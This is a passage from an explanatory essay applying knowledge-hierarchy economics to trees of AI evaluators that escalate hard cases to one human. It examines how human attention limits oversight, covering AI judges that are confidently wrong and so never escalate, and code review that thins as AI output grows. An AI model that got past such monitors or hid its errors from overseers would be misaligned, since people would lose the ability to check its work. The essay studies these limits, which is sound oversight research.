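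An organisation can also lack a layer because too few problems would reach it. If the expert in the fifth layer can work for only one organisation, she is idle 20% of the time when it has 10,000 workers and 92% of the time when it has 1,000. A small organisation may therefore have to leave its hardest problems unsolved or take them to an outside expert who also serves other organisations.

### When people differ in ability

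The people in Garicano's model all start out the same and differ only in what they choose to learn. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2005; journal version 2006), some people learn more easily than others, so doubling an organisation means hiring experts who are less able than the first ones.

In this theory, better experts also lead better workers. When *h* is 0.25, an expert can serve 20 workers if they solve 80% of their problems, and 40 if they solve 90%. Suppose one expert can solve 99% of all problems and another 95%. If the better expert leads the 40 better workers, the two teams solve 58.6 problems per period. If she leads the 20 weaker workers, the teams solve 57.8. Her extra knowledge is worth more in the larger team, which is the one with the better workers.

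The best experts can charge a great deal for their time. Someone who can solve every problem produces one unit per period on her own, but if other people bring her only the problems they cannot solve, she can solve 1/*h* of them per period, or four when *h* is 0.25. In a simpler version with one layer of experts, competition for the best expert's time raises her income to exactly 1/*h*, so any fall in *h* increases it. François Geerolf later showed that the same matching process can turn tiny differences in skill into very unequal firm sizes, and his version fits the sizes of French firms well.

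The hierarchy in this theory need not be a single firm. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that three arrangements lead to the same result. A firm can employ its experts as managers, workers can pay outside consultants for answers, or people can sell the problems they cannot solve to someone who knows more. The top expert's limited time restricts the size of the hierarchy in every case, but the size of the firm depends on the arrangement.

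### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

Information technology can lower *c* by making knowledge easier to acquire, as a searchable database does, or lower *h* by making communication easier, as email and mobile phones did. Both changes reduce the cost of production, but they have opposite effects on how much workers decide for themselves.

The next table uses the same assumptions as the previous one, except that the firm has one layer of experts and can hire any number of them.

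| | Problems that workers solve themselves | Workers per expert | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.3, *h* = 0.25 | 45% | 7.3 | 1.48 |
| Cheaper knowledge (*c* = 0.2) | 57% | 9.3 | 1.37 |
| Cheaper communication (*h* = 0.2) | 33% | 7.5 | 1.42 |

When knowledge gets cheaper, workers learn more and ask less often, so each expert can help more of them. When communication gets easier, each answer takes less of an expert's time, but the firm also saves money by teaching its workers less, so they ask more questions. These two effects on the span almost cancel. In this example the best span is 1/*c* + 1 + *z*, where *z* is the number of units that an expert learns. *h* affects the span only through *z*.

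Cheaper communication makes it worthwhile to add layers, because problems can be passed further up. Cheaper knowledge tends to remove layers, because people lower down can solve more without help, though in the 2005 model this happens only if communication is costly enough. In that model, cheaper communication also widens spans, so the small change in the table should not be taken as a general rule.

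### How French manufacturers grow

The best evidence on layers comes from France. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) combined company accounts with records of employees' jobs, hours and pay for 2002 to 2007. Their data cover about 90% of value added in French manufacturing in those years, with 553,125 firm-year observations before matching and cleaning. They sorted employees into four ranks by occupation: clerks and blue-collar workers, supervisors, senior staff, and directors. They count the workers as a layer, so a firm with all four ranks has four layers, three of them managers.

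Larger firms had more ranks. The average firm with one rank added about €200,000 of value a year, and the average firm with four added €8.9 million. Between 62% and 71% of firms kept the same number of ranks from one year to the next, and most of the others added or dropped just one. The firms that added a rank had usually grown faster than similar firms in the two years before, as expected if they were approaching the size at which another rank becomes profitable.

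The theory predicts that when a firm adds a new top layer, the people below should earn less on average, because the new experts can handle rare problems and everyone else needs to know less. A firm that grows without a new layer has to make everyone more knowledgeable and should pay them more. Caliendo and colleagues found both patterns. Average pay in the existing layers fell by about 12%, relative to the general trend, when firms added layers, and rose by about as much when firms dropped them. In firms that kept all four layers, a 10% increase in value added went with pay about 1.7% higher at the bottom and 2.2% higher at the top.

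The 12% is an average of very different changes. When firms went from three ranks to four, average pay fell by about 2% among workers, 6% among supervisors and 18% among senior staff. When firms went from two ranks to three, it fell by about 5% among workers and more than 20% among supervisors. The theory predicts the largest falls just below the new layer, where the new manager's knowledge is the closest substitute for employees' own.

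Firms reduced average pay by promoting or dismissing the best-paid people in a rank and hiring cheaper ones, who tended to have less work experience, rather than by cutting individual wages. Changes in job titles could explain part of the fall, because calling the best-paid worker a supervisor lowers the average among the remaining workers. But renaming jobs does not change the distribution of pay across the whole firm, and Caliendo and colleagues found that pay in the lower part of that distribution also fell.

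Some of the evidence fits the theory less well. Only 56.5% of firms with four ranks were pyramids, with more hours worked in each rank than in the one above it. The theory also predicts that when a firm adds a rank, hours grow proportionally more in the higher existing ranks than in the lower ones, but in most cases the opposite happened. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that firms may find it easier to hire quickly for lower ranks, or that communication costs change as firms reorganise.

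They stress that the study does not estimate causal effects. *Exporting and Organizational Change*, a later study by Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, follows French firms that start exporting. Those that expand substantially add layers and pay less on average in the existing ones, and those that expand a little do neither. The paper uses differences in where firms' exports went before the study period to test whether exporting causes these changes, and reports some evidence that it does.

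### Partners and associates in law offices

Law offices are a good place to test the theory because knowledge is their main input. *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2005) uses confidential records on thousands of American law offices from the 1992 Census of Services. Partners share in the firm's profits and work with salaried associates, who usually do the tasks that need less knowledge.

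Their theory combines hierarchy with specialisation. Legal problems arrive at random, so a lawyer who handles only tax cases in a small town will often have nothing to do. In a larger market, specialists can count on steady work, so it is worth learning their field in depth. But they gain from this knowledge only if somebody else handles the easy cases. Larger markets should therefore have more lawyers who work in hierarchies and more associates per partner.

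Garicano and Hubbard found that in larger markets, a larger share of lawyers worked in offices with at least one associate. The share of lawyers who were partners in such offices stayed about the same, while the number of associates per partner rose. The pattern also appeared among small, isolated markets and among firms of the same size. It was much weaker for the ratio of lawyers to non-lawyers, where regulation restricts which work each group may do.

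Lawyers also specialised more in offices with more associates. In offices with no associates, 45% of lawyers worked mainly in one field, compared with more than 80% in offices with at least one associate per partner. These are averages from a single year, so they do not show what happens when a given office hires more associates.

Later work by the same two economists, summarised in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey, looked at lawyers' earnings. Associates earned more in offices where partners earned more, as expected if able people work together, but strong demand for an office's services could also raise the pay of both. Lawyers who worked alone earned more than associates but less than partners in large firms, except in some very large cities.

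### Databases and networks

In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of technology affect firms differently, using data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. According to the survey, the data cover about 1,000 firms and combine a management questionnaire with records of the technology the firms used.

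Enterprise resource planning software, which gives plant managers up-to-date information about the whole business, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing, which helps production workers solve technical problems, served as proxies for easier access to knowledge. Data networks within the firm were the proxy for easier communication. Plant managers and workers had more autonomy in firms with the planning and design technologies, and spans of control were wider. In firms with better networks, both groups had less autonomy, because plant managers took over decisions from workers and head office took over decisions from plant managers.

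A firm that already wants to centralise may buy a network for that reason, which would produce the same correlation. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulations, and their findings held. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note in their survey that the study still makes no causal claims about the mechanism.

### Explanations based on incentives

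Garicano and Hubbard argue that many law offices do not fit theories based on monitoring or coordination, because those theories require several subordinates whose work a superior has to compare or combine. In their data, 11% of offices had exactly one associate, and among offices with associates, one was the most common number. Rivalry for promotion within the office cannot explain these one-associate offices either, since the associate has nobody to compete with. But a partner can check whether a single associate is working hard, so these offices rule out only theories in which supervision depends on a team.

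Partners and associates also have different contracts. Partners share the profits, which may motivate them to pass cases to the right colleague or to choose good colleagues. Garicano and Hubbard say their results are not evidence for or against such explanations.

The French pay data also fit an explanation based on monitoring. Employers may pay well so that employees have something to lose if they are caught slacking. A firm that adds a layer of supervisors can watch its employees more closely and may not need to pay them as much. The fall in experience among new employees favours the knowledge theory, but Caliendo and colleagues estimated experience because their records did not include it. They also use pay to measure knowledge, which is reasonable only if pay reflects what people know and not how hard they are to supervise.

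Technology could also affect autonomy through incentives. Planning software shows head office what each plant is doing, so head office may leave decisions to plant managers because it can see whether they abuse their freedom. The theory of knowledge hierarchies instead attributes the change to managers knowing more. Separating the two explanations would require data on who solved each problem and whether the people below them had tried and failed or had not tried. None of these studies has such data.

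### The limit under perfect monitoring

Honesty affects whether experts work inside firms or as outside consultants. A consultant can pretend to know more than he does, and a producer who hires him can pretend that a hard question is easy. William Fuchs, Garicano and Luis Rayo showed that simple one-off deals between consultants and producers are then inefficient. They also showed that a firm-like contract solves the problem by having the expert keep the profits and pay the producers according to results. With perfect monitoring, producers would not need such a contract, and more experts could work as consultants.

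Perfect monitoring would not remove the limit that a single person at the top puts on the hierarchy. Nobody in Garicano's model shirks. Workers pass on only the problems they cannot solve, and experts spend all their time on those problems. Monitoring would not shorten the time an expert needs to understand a problem or reduce the share of problems that the people below her cannot solve, so the expert at the top of the example could still serve no more than 12,500 workers.

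## AI evaluators that escalate to a human

Experts are scarce in Garicano's model because each of them has to learn separately and can answer only so many questions. A developer can train an AI model once and run as many copies as the hardware allows, so the only cost of another AI expert is running it. But nobody can copy the human at the root of a tree of AI evaluators, so the limit on a hierarchy with one person at the top still applies.

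### Experts for rent

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added copyable experts to Garicano's model. A person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems they can solve. Firms have at most two layers. An expert, called a "solver", can help 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*, where *h* is again the helping cost. AI agents all have the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$, and each needs one unit of computing power. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together.

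In this model, a firm never uses AI agents to help other AI agents, because they can all solve exactly the same problems. Likewise, copies of one model in an evaluator tree can divide up the claims and combine reports, but escalating a hard case to another copy adds no knowledge.

Escalating from one AI evaluator to another makes sense only if the models differ. In a firm, workers leave rare problems to experts because teaching every worker would cost too much. A model has to learn something only once, so the main reason to use a less knowledgeable model in the bottom layer is that a larger one costs more to run. Ide and Talamàs find that if several models need similar amounts of computing power, firms use only the best one. They keep a weaker model only if it needs much less.

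*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probabilities but writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. Sending 100,000 cases to GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1,200, so the stronger expert is more expensive but hardly scarce.

### How AI changes the size of teams

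Ide and Talamàs show that AI can make the best human expert's team smaller or larger. Suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *h* is 0.5. Without AI, the best workers can solve about 76% of problems, and the best expert supervises 8.5 of these workers. If she instead supervises AI agents that can solve 42.5% of problems, her span falls to 3.5 because the agents need help more often than the workers did. If the agents can solve 85%, her span rises to 13.3.

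She earns more with the smaller team because AI agents are cheap. When computing power is plentiful, renting an agent costs only as much as it could produce without help. With weak AI, the least knowledgeable solvers instead get larger teams, because they now help workers who know more than their previous ones did. When AI knows as much as human solvers, some of those solvers return to routine work, and all who remain solvers have larger teams.

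The evidence for these predictions is mostly anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over some of the analysts' work. This finding fits the prediction that the best experts turn to supervising AI, but the study does not measure anyone's span.

The results also depend on AI agents taking on problems themselves. If they could only give advice, every problem would have to start with a person. Total output would then be lower, although the least knowledgeable people would earn more. Evaluators in a tree do take on cases themselves, so the tree can issue far more verdicts than its human could.

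### A root who knows less than the evaluators

Knowledge rises with rank in Garicano's model, and Ide and Talamàs keep this feature. No firm in their model hires a solver who knows less than its workers. A person with knowledge *z* who supervises AI agents earns

$$n\,(z - z_{AI}),$$

where *n* is the number of agents. Her income depends on what she knows beyond what the agents know, and it is zero if she knows only as much as they do. In an extension where there is more computing power than work, everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed.

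An evaluator tree may reverse this order. The evaluators may know more law, chemistry or programming than the human at the root, who is there because she has the authority to accept or reject the work and knows what she wants from it. Suppose an evaluator finds that one of the 4,096 claims rests on an estimate with a 20% margin of error. Only the human can decide whether that margin is small enough for her purpose.

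The human is then the expert on what she wants, and much of the model still applies. Evaluators should learn to settle the common questions about this themselves and send her only the rare ones. Each question takes up her time whether or not she has a good answer, and her time limits how many verdicts the tree can issue.

The conclusion that harder problems should go to higher ranks does not apply to questions of fact. If evaluators are right on 70% of the factual cases they find difficult and the human is right on 60%, letting her decide those cases lowers the tree's accuracy and takes up her time. Those cases should go to a stronger model, if there is one. Escalation does not solve the separate problem of checking the work of models that know more than their evaluator.

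Copying also makes it easy to pass on the human's answers. A developer can add one of her rulings to the instructions of all 584 AI evaluators at once, whereas a firm that wants 10,000 workers to handle a new kind of problem has to teach each of them. The number of escalations can therefore fall over time, as long as she states her rulings clearly enough for the evaluators to apply them to new cases.

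### Forty-eight cases a day

A human who spends ten minutes on each case can settle 48 in an eight-hour day. If the tree issues 100,000 verdicts a day, enough for about 24 documents of 4,096 claims each, it can escalate fewer than one verdict in 2,000, or about two per document.

| Share of verdicts escalated | Cases per day | People needed at ten minutes a case | Time per case if one person handles them all |
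|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048% | 48 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 1,000 | 21 | 29 seconds |
| 5% | 5,000 | 105 | 6 seconds |
| 25% | 25,000 | 521 | 1 second |
| 74% | 74,000 | 1,542 | less than half a second |

Layers of increasingly capable models could reduce the share of cases that reaches her. If every layer settled 80% of the cases it received, as in Garicano's model with the numbers used earlier, five AI layers would leave 32 cases out of 100,000. But each model would have to settle most of the cases that the models below it could not, and there may not be five models that differ that much in capability.

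Her time also limits how many of the evaluators' mistakes she can correct. If 1% of the 100,000 verdicts are wrong, there are 1,000 mistakes. Even if the evaluators escalated only wrong verdicts, she would correct 48 of them and 952 would remain. If half of the escalated cases were false alarms, she would correct 24. She can therefore correct every mistake only if the evaluators are wrong less than once in 2,000 verdicts.

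### Knowing when to ask

Workers in Garicano's model always know when they cannot solve a problem, but an AI evaluator can be confident and wrong. In one test, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used GPT-4 as the judge and accepted its verdicts whenever its stated confidence was at least 85%. If that confidence had been accurate, people would have agreed with at least 85% of the accepted verdicts. On two of the four datasets, no run reached 85% agreement. A separately trained estimate of confidence did much better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may judge their own confidence better.

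Li and colleagues tested escalation from JEV to GPT-6. JEV judged which of two answers was better. If its confidence was above a threshold, the system accepted the verdict; otherwise it sent the pair to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, with the threshold fixed in advance, the system escalated 31%. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

It had to escalate 25% of pairs on RewardBench, a broad set of comparisons, and 65% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions about whether an answer is correct. On two new sets of such questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Escalating 74% of those pairs matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost.

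These rates suit a system in which GPT-6 handles the escalated cases. If people handled them, the lowest rate would require 521 people for 100,000 verdicts a day. A tree can use such a system for its lower layers, but it needs another way to cut GPT-6's cases to 48.

Using GPT-6's own confidence to choose which cases to escalate would miss many of its mistakes. Li and colleagues found that, in single judgements of pairs, between 25% and 41% of GPT-6's errors had a stated confidence of at least 90%. For JEV, the less accurate judge, the range was 12% to 21%. Escalation based on confidence would therefore miss a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes.

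Evaluators also make far more than one error per 2,000 verdicts when their confidence is high. When JEV's confidence was at least 90%, its verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6 on the same items. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the error rate would have to be about a hundred times lower for one human to catch every mistake.

Confidence was least useful when the task was misleading or vague. JEV was worse at recognising its own errors when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On free-form prose with no reference text, every language model in the test was close to chance but still confident. Adding judges does not always help. Li and colleagues cite a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

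*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that searches the web when its confidence is low. If its confidence is still low after the search, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a person. The method uses examples labelled by people to set the confidence required for a verdict, which guarantees that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts given stays below a chosen level. The guarantee does not limit how many cases a person would have to review. In the experiments, nobody reviewed the flagged cases, which were left out of the automated evaluation.

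People also have to check whether a threshold works. Li and colleagues found that setting the threshold with a cautious rule and about 100 labelled examples from the task reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. At ten minutes each, the human would need about two working days to label the examples. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 2,000 accepted verdicts is wrong, she would have to check about 6,000 of them without finding a mistake, which would take 125 working days.

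### When people check every answer

An organisation that does not trust its AI's confidence can have people check all of the AI's answers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models this rule in a knowledge hierarchy with one layer of workers and one of experts. The AI gives wrong answers that look right, so a person has to check every answer. The firm chooses how much its workers should know and how many experts it needs.

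In one version, AI does the easiest share *r* of the tasks, workers check its output, and they redo the work when they find a mistake. If checking takes $t_v$ units of a worker's time, redoing takes $t_r$, and the AI is wrong with probability *e*, the firm needs

$$1 - r + (t_v + e\,t_r)\,r$$

workers for every problem it receives per period. Workers must know at least as much as the AI, because otherwise they could not recognise its mistakes. The next table applies the model's formulas with an error rate of 10%, and otherwise uses values from one of the paper's own examples.

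| Share of tasks AI does | Workers needed | Share of problems workers can solve themselves | Experts needed | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 41% | 0.30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 51% | 0.24 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.44 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 80% | 0.10 | 5.84 |

The span falls at first because AI replaces workers faster than it reduces the need for experts. As AI takes over harder tasks, the firm hires workers with more knowledge to check them. These workers ask fewer questions, so the number of experts falls quickly and the span then rises.

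In another version, AI answers the workers' questions and experts check its answers. Because help is cheaper, the firm then hires workers who know less, and they ask more questions. With the values from another of the paper's examples and the same error rate, the span drops from 3.6 to 2.1 as soon as the firm adopts AI. It then rises as the AI improves, but never above 3.8, because an expert still has to check every AI answer.

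Xu and colleagues find the same fall and rise when AI helps workers or experts with their tasks instead of doing the tasks for them. They note that this fits studies in which junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI while senior employment remained stable. Those studies did not measure spans, and other causes could explain the pattern. Xu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold best where people can check whether an answer is correct, as in software or law.

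The checking rule would make a large evaluator tree pointless. If the human had to confirm every verdict, even at a minute each, she could confirm only 480 a day, fewer than an eighth of the verdicts on one document. The rule also requires the checker to know at least as much as the AI, so it cannot work when the human at the root knows less than the evaluators.

### What happened to code review

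Software companies already have more AI output than people can check carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses data from a company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change.

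Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The study's main estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes, is that AI use had raised output by about 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and estimates of the average effect of starting range from 14% to 42% depending on the method.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of pull requests without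 leaving a comment.

On these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number each reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. As in Garicano's model, each expert could handle only a limited number of cases. The company kept pace by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

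The company's measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. This may mean that automated review was good enough or that much of the earlier human review had found little. But these measures can miss defects that take a long time to appear, so the study does not rule out a decline in quality. Its figures on review are company-wide trends at a single firm with generous AI budgets, so they do not prove that AI caused the decline in human review.

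Studies of other projects support the same conclusion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

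That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people. The review rate among contributors the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without signs of AI use.

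When people do review AI-written code, it may take them more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. The company study found no increase in rounds, although AI-written changes took longer to get through review.

### Whether human checking stays scarce

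Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy will come to depend on how much people can verify. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could check in seconds. For longer tasks, they expect firms to release unchecked work because it is profitable. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both may miss the same errors.

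Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and do not test it. The results with JEV suggest that the warning about AI checkers is too broad, since cheap models do well on tasks where the verdict can be read directly from the text. The warning is more convincing for confident errors that several judges share. Catalini and colleagues also argue that AI could reduce the supply of people at the root. Experts learn by doing routine work, so if AI does all of it, fewer people will become able to judge the difficult cases.

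Even with perfect monitoring, the attention of the human at the root would still be scarce. Monitoring would reveal whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment had read it. It could be used to make reviewers who had skipped the reading do it, but the queue would then grow longer. AI evaluators would report their confidence honestly, but the human would still not hear about the cases where they were confident but wrong.

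It also would not keep the human herself attentive, because she has no superior to monitor her. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, which found that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. If one accepted verdict in 2,000 is wrong and the human spends all her time checking randomly chosen accepted verdicts, she will find a mistake about once every 42 working days.

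## Keeping interdependent work consistent

Escalation works only if somebody notices that a case is doubtful. Suppose a document gives a trial's enrollment as 412 patients in one section, but the treatment groups listed in another section add up to 390. Each claim looks fine on its own, so two evaluators checking them separately pass them with full confidence and have no reason to ask for help. To find the error, somebody has to compare the two claims. The time and resources spent making separate pieces of work fit together are a coordination cost, which can limit the size of a team even if everyone in it does their own part well.

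### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely workers can divide a job. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published as an article in 1992) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists more often sets the limit.

In their model, a product requires many tasks, and output depends on the task that the team does worst. A team of *n* people divides the tasks equally, so each member has *n* times as much time for each task as someone who does everything alone. Members spend part of this time learning the task and the rest doing it. Learning pays off more when a person does the same task for longer, so output per member rises with the size of the team. Subtracting the cost of coordination gives net output per member:

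$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}.$$

Here *H* is the general knowledge that members bring with them, θ measures how much specialisation adds, and λ and β describe how coordination costs grow. *A* and γ are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best team size:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\lambda \beta}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

This holds if β is larger than θ. If β is smaller, the gains from specialisation eventually outgrow the costs, and only the size of the market stops the team from growing.

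Suppose θ is 0.5, β is 1 and $A H^{\gamma}$ is 1. The best team then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Best team size | Output per member before coordination costs | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Halving λ quadruples the best team size. If the team had stayed at 25 members, halving λ from 0.1 would have raised net output per member only to 3.75. Coordination takes up half of output in every row, because a team with a lower λ grows until coordination takes up half of its output again. A large organisation that uses much of its output for coordination may therefore be quite good at coordinating.

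Some of these costs come from motives. Becker and Murphy count conflicts between employers and employees as coordination costs, along with breakdowns in communication. Perfect monitoring would remove the conflicts. If shirking accounted for half of a λ of 0.1, perfect monitoring would let the team grow from 25 members to 100, but the other half of λ would keep it from growing further.

Copies of one AI model also gain less from specialising, because they all start with the same knowledge. With θ at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the best team has two members instead of 100. Developers may still divide work among copies to read more or finish sooner, but the team-size model doesn't include those gains.

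### Links between people

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, explained why coordination costs grow with the team in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If every member has to coordinate with every other member, a team of *n* people has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links. Three people have three links, ten have 45, and the 585 evaluators in the running example would have 170,820. Each member has *n* − 1 links to look after, so the cost per member grows in proportion to the size of the team, as it does in the table above. Brooks used the count to help explain why adding people to a late software project can make it later.

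A tree needs far fewer links, 584 in total, because every evaluator except the human at the root reports to one other. Nobody has more than nine links, however large the tree becomes. If links were the only burden of coordination, the burden per member would stop growing with size and there would no longer be a best size.

People need links with each other because their work is interdependent, so changing who reports to whom does not change which claims have to agree.

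### Where two claims first meet

The 4,096 claims form 8,386,560 pairs. For each pair, some evaluator in the tree covers both claims, but that evaluator is usually high up.

| Where the two claims first meet | Pairs | Share of all pairs | What that evaluator reads about each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom layer | 14,336 | 0.17% | The claim itself |
| Second layer | 114,688 | 1.4% | About 62 tokens |
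| Third layer | 917,504 | 10.9% | About 8 tokens |
| The human at the root | 7,340,032 | 87.5% | About 1 token |

An evaluator reads both claims in full only for the 14,336 pairs in the first row. For seven pairs in eight, the human is the first who could notice a contradiction, and she sees eight summaries, each covering 512 claims. She will find the mismatch between 412 and 390 patients only if both numbers survived three rounds of summarising.

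The human's share of the pairs depends on her span and hardly at all on the size of the tree. It would be about half if she read two reports and 98% if she read 64. A fifth layer, however, would multiply the claims and the evaluators by about eight, and the pairs by 64, to about 537 million.

Brooks's count also applies to the reports that one evaluator reads. To check that eight reports agree with one another, she has to compare 28 pairs. If each comparison takes her a minute, this adds 28 minutes to the hour she already needs for reading. With 16 reports, the comparisons would take two hours. In Radner's model, the time an evaluator needs grows in proportion to the span, but the time for a full consistency check grows with its square. This favours narrow spans, which need more layers and therefore more summaries.

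### Contradictions and shared assumptions

Most pairs of claims are unrelated. If the document is a list of quotations and the human wants to know how many are wrong, evaluators in the tree can check each one separately against its source and add up the errors, with no loss from splitting up the list.

Suppose instead that each claim has to agree with six others, which makes 12,288 pairs that matter. If these pairs were scattered at random through the document, about 21 would share a first evaluator and about 10,750 would not reach the same evaluator until the root. Fewer pairs are so widely separated in real documents, because writers put related claims close together. But a report's summary is usually far from its data, and a contradiction between the two can be more serious than one between neighbouring paragraphs.

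A false assumption shared by many claims is harder to catch than a contradiction, because the claims still agree with each other. Suppose 1,000 of the claims rely on the same dataset, which has a 5% chance of being seriously flawed. The expected number of false claims is 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. An evaluator who checks whether a claim follows from the dataset will correctly find that it does. Reading a sample of 20 of these claims wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because every reader takes the dataset for granted. If the document never states that the dataset is reliable, that assumption may not be among the 4,096 claims.

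Perfect monitoring does not help with either problem. The human would see that the evaluators who read "412" and "390" both worked carefully and reported honestly.

### Putting related claims together

One remedy is to group the claims by what they depend on instead of by their order in the document. Evaluators could first list the quantities and assumptions that each claim uses, and software could then sort the claims by these lists. If there are four claims about each of 1,024 quantities, only 6,144 pairs need comparing. Another 512 evaluators could do this by taking two quantities each. Regrouping doubles the bottom layer but avoids checking the other eight million pairs.

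Sorting only catches the connections that somebody thought to sort by. A claim may also use a dataset, an exchange rate and a definition, and would then belong in several groups, while a tree has only one place for it. Developers can get around this by giving the same claim to several evaluators. In principle, they could overlap the assignments so much that every pair of claims comes before some evaluator:

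| Claims each evaluator reads | Evaluators needed to cover every pair | Times each claim is read |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 299,520 | 585 |
| 64 | 4,160 | 65 |
| 512 | 72 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

The first row follows because each claim has 4,095 possible partners, and an evaluator with eight claims covers only seven of them at a time. Full coverage takes much less work with longer context, and a model with a large enough window could read all the claims at once. But a model won't necessarily compare two claims in the same window. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 almost always failed when it had to compare nearly every pair of lines.

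A little overlap between evaluators is worth having only if developers choose it deliberately. If they shuffled the claims at random and repeated the bottom layer 100 times, a given pair of claims would have a 16% chance of ever sharing an evaluator.

Evaluators could also keep a shared memory. Whenever one of them reads a claim about the number of patients, it would record the figure where the others can find it and check whether anyone has already recorded a different one. The number of lookups grows with the number of claims, not the number of pairs of claims. But the evaluators have to use the same name for the same quantity, which brings back the problem of common languages that Crémer and colleagues analysed. They also need a second pass to catch assumptions that turn out to be wrong after other evaluators have relied on them. A wrong entry in the shared memory misleads every branch,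 whereas a mistake in an ordinary report affects only the evaluators above it.

### Teams of AI agents with equal budgets

Researchers have started to measure the overhead of coordination among AI agents. The most detailed comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 260 configurations of single agents and teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

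They used four kinds of team, typically with three agents doing the work. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an additional agent, the orchestrator, which hands out parts of the task, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

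| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per attempt | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns compared with a single agent | | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The overhead of 58% to 515% therefore counts extra turns, not extra tokens. For all these turns, the teams were on average no better than one agent, but the averages conceal large differences between tasks:

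| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
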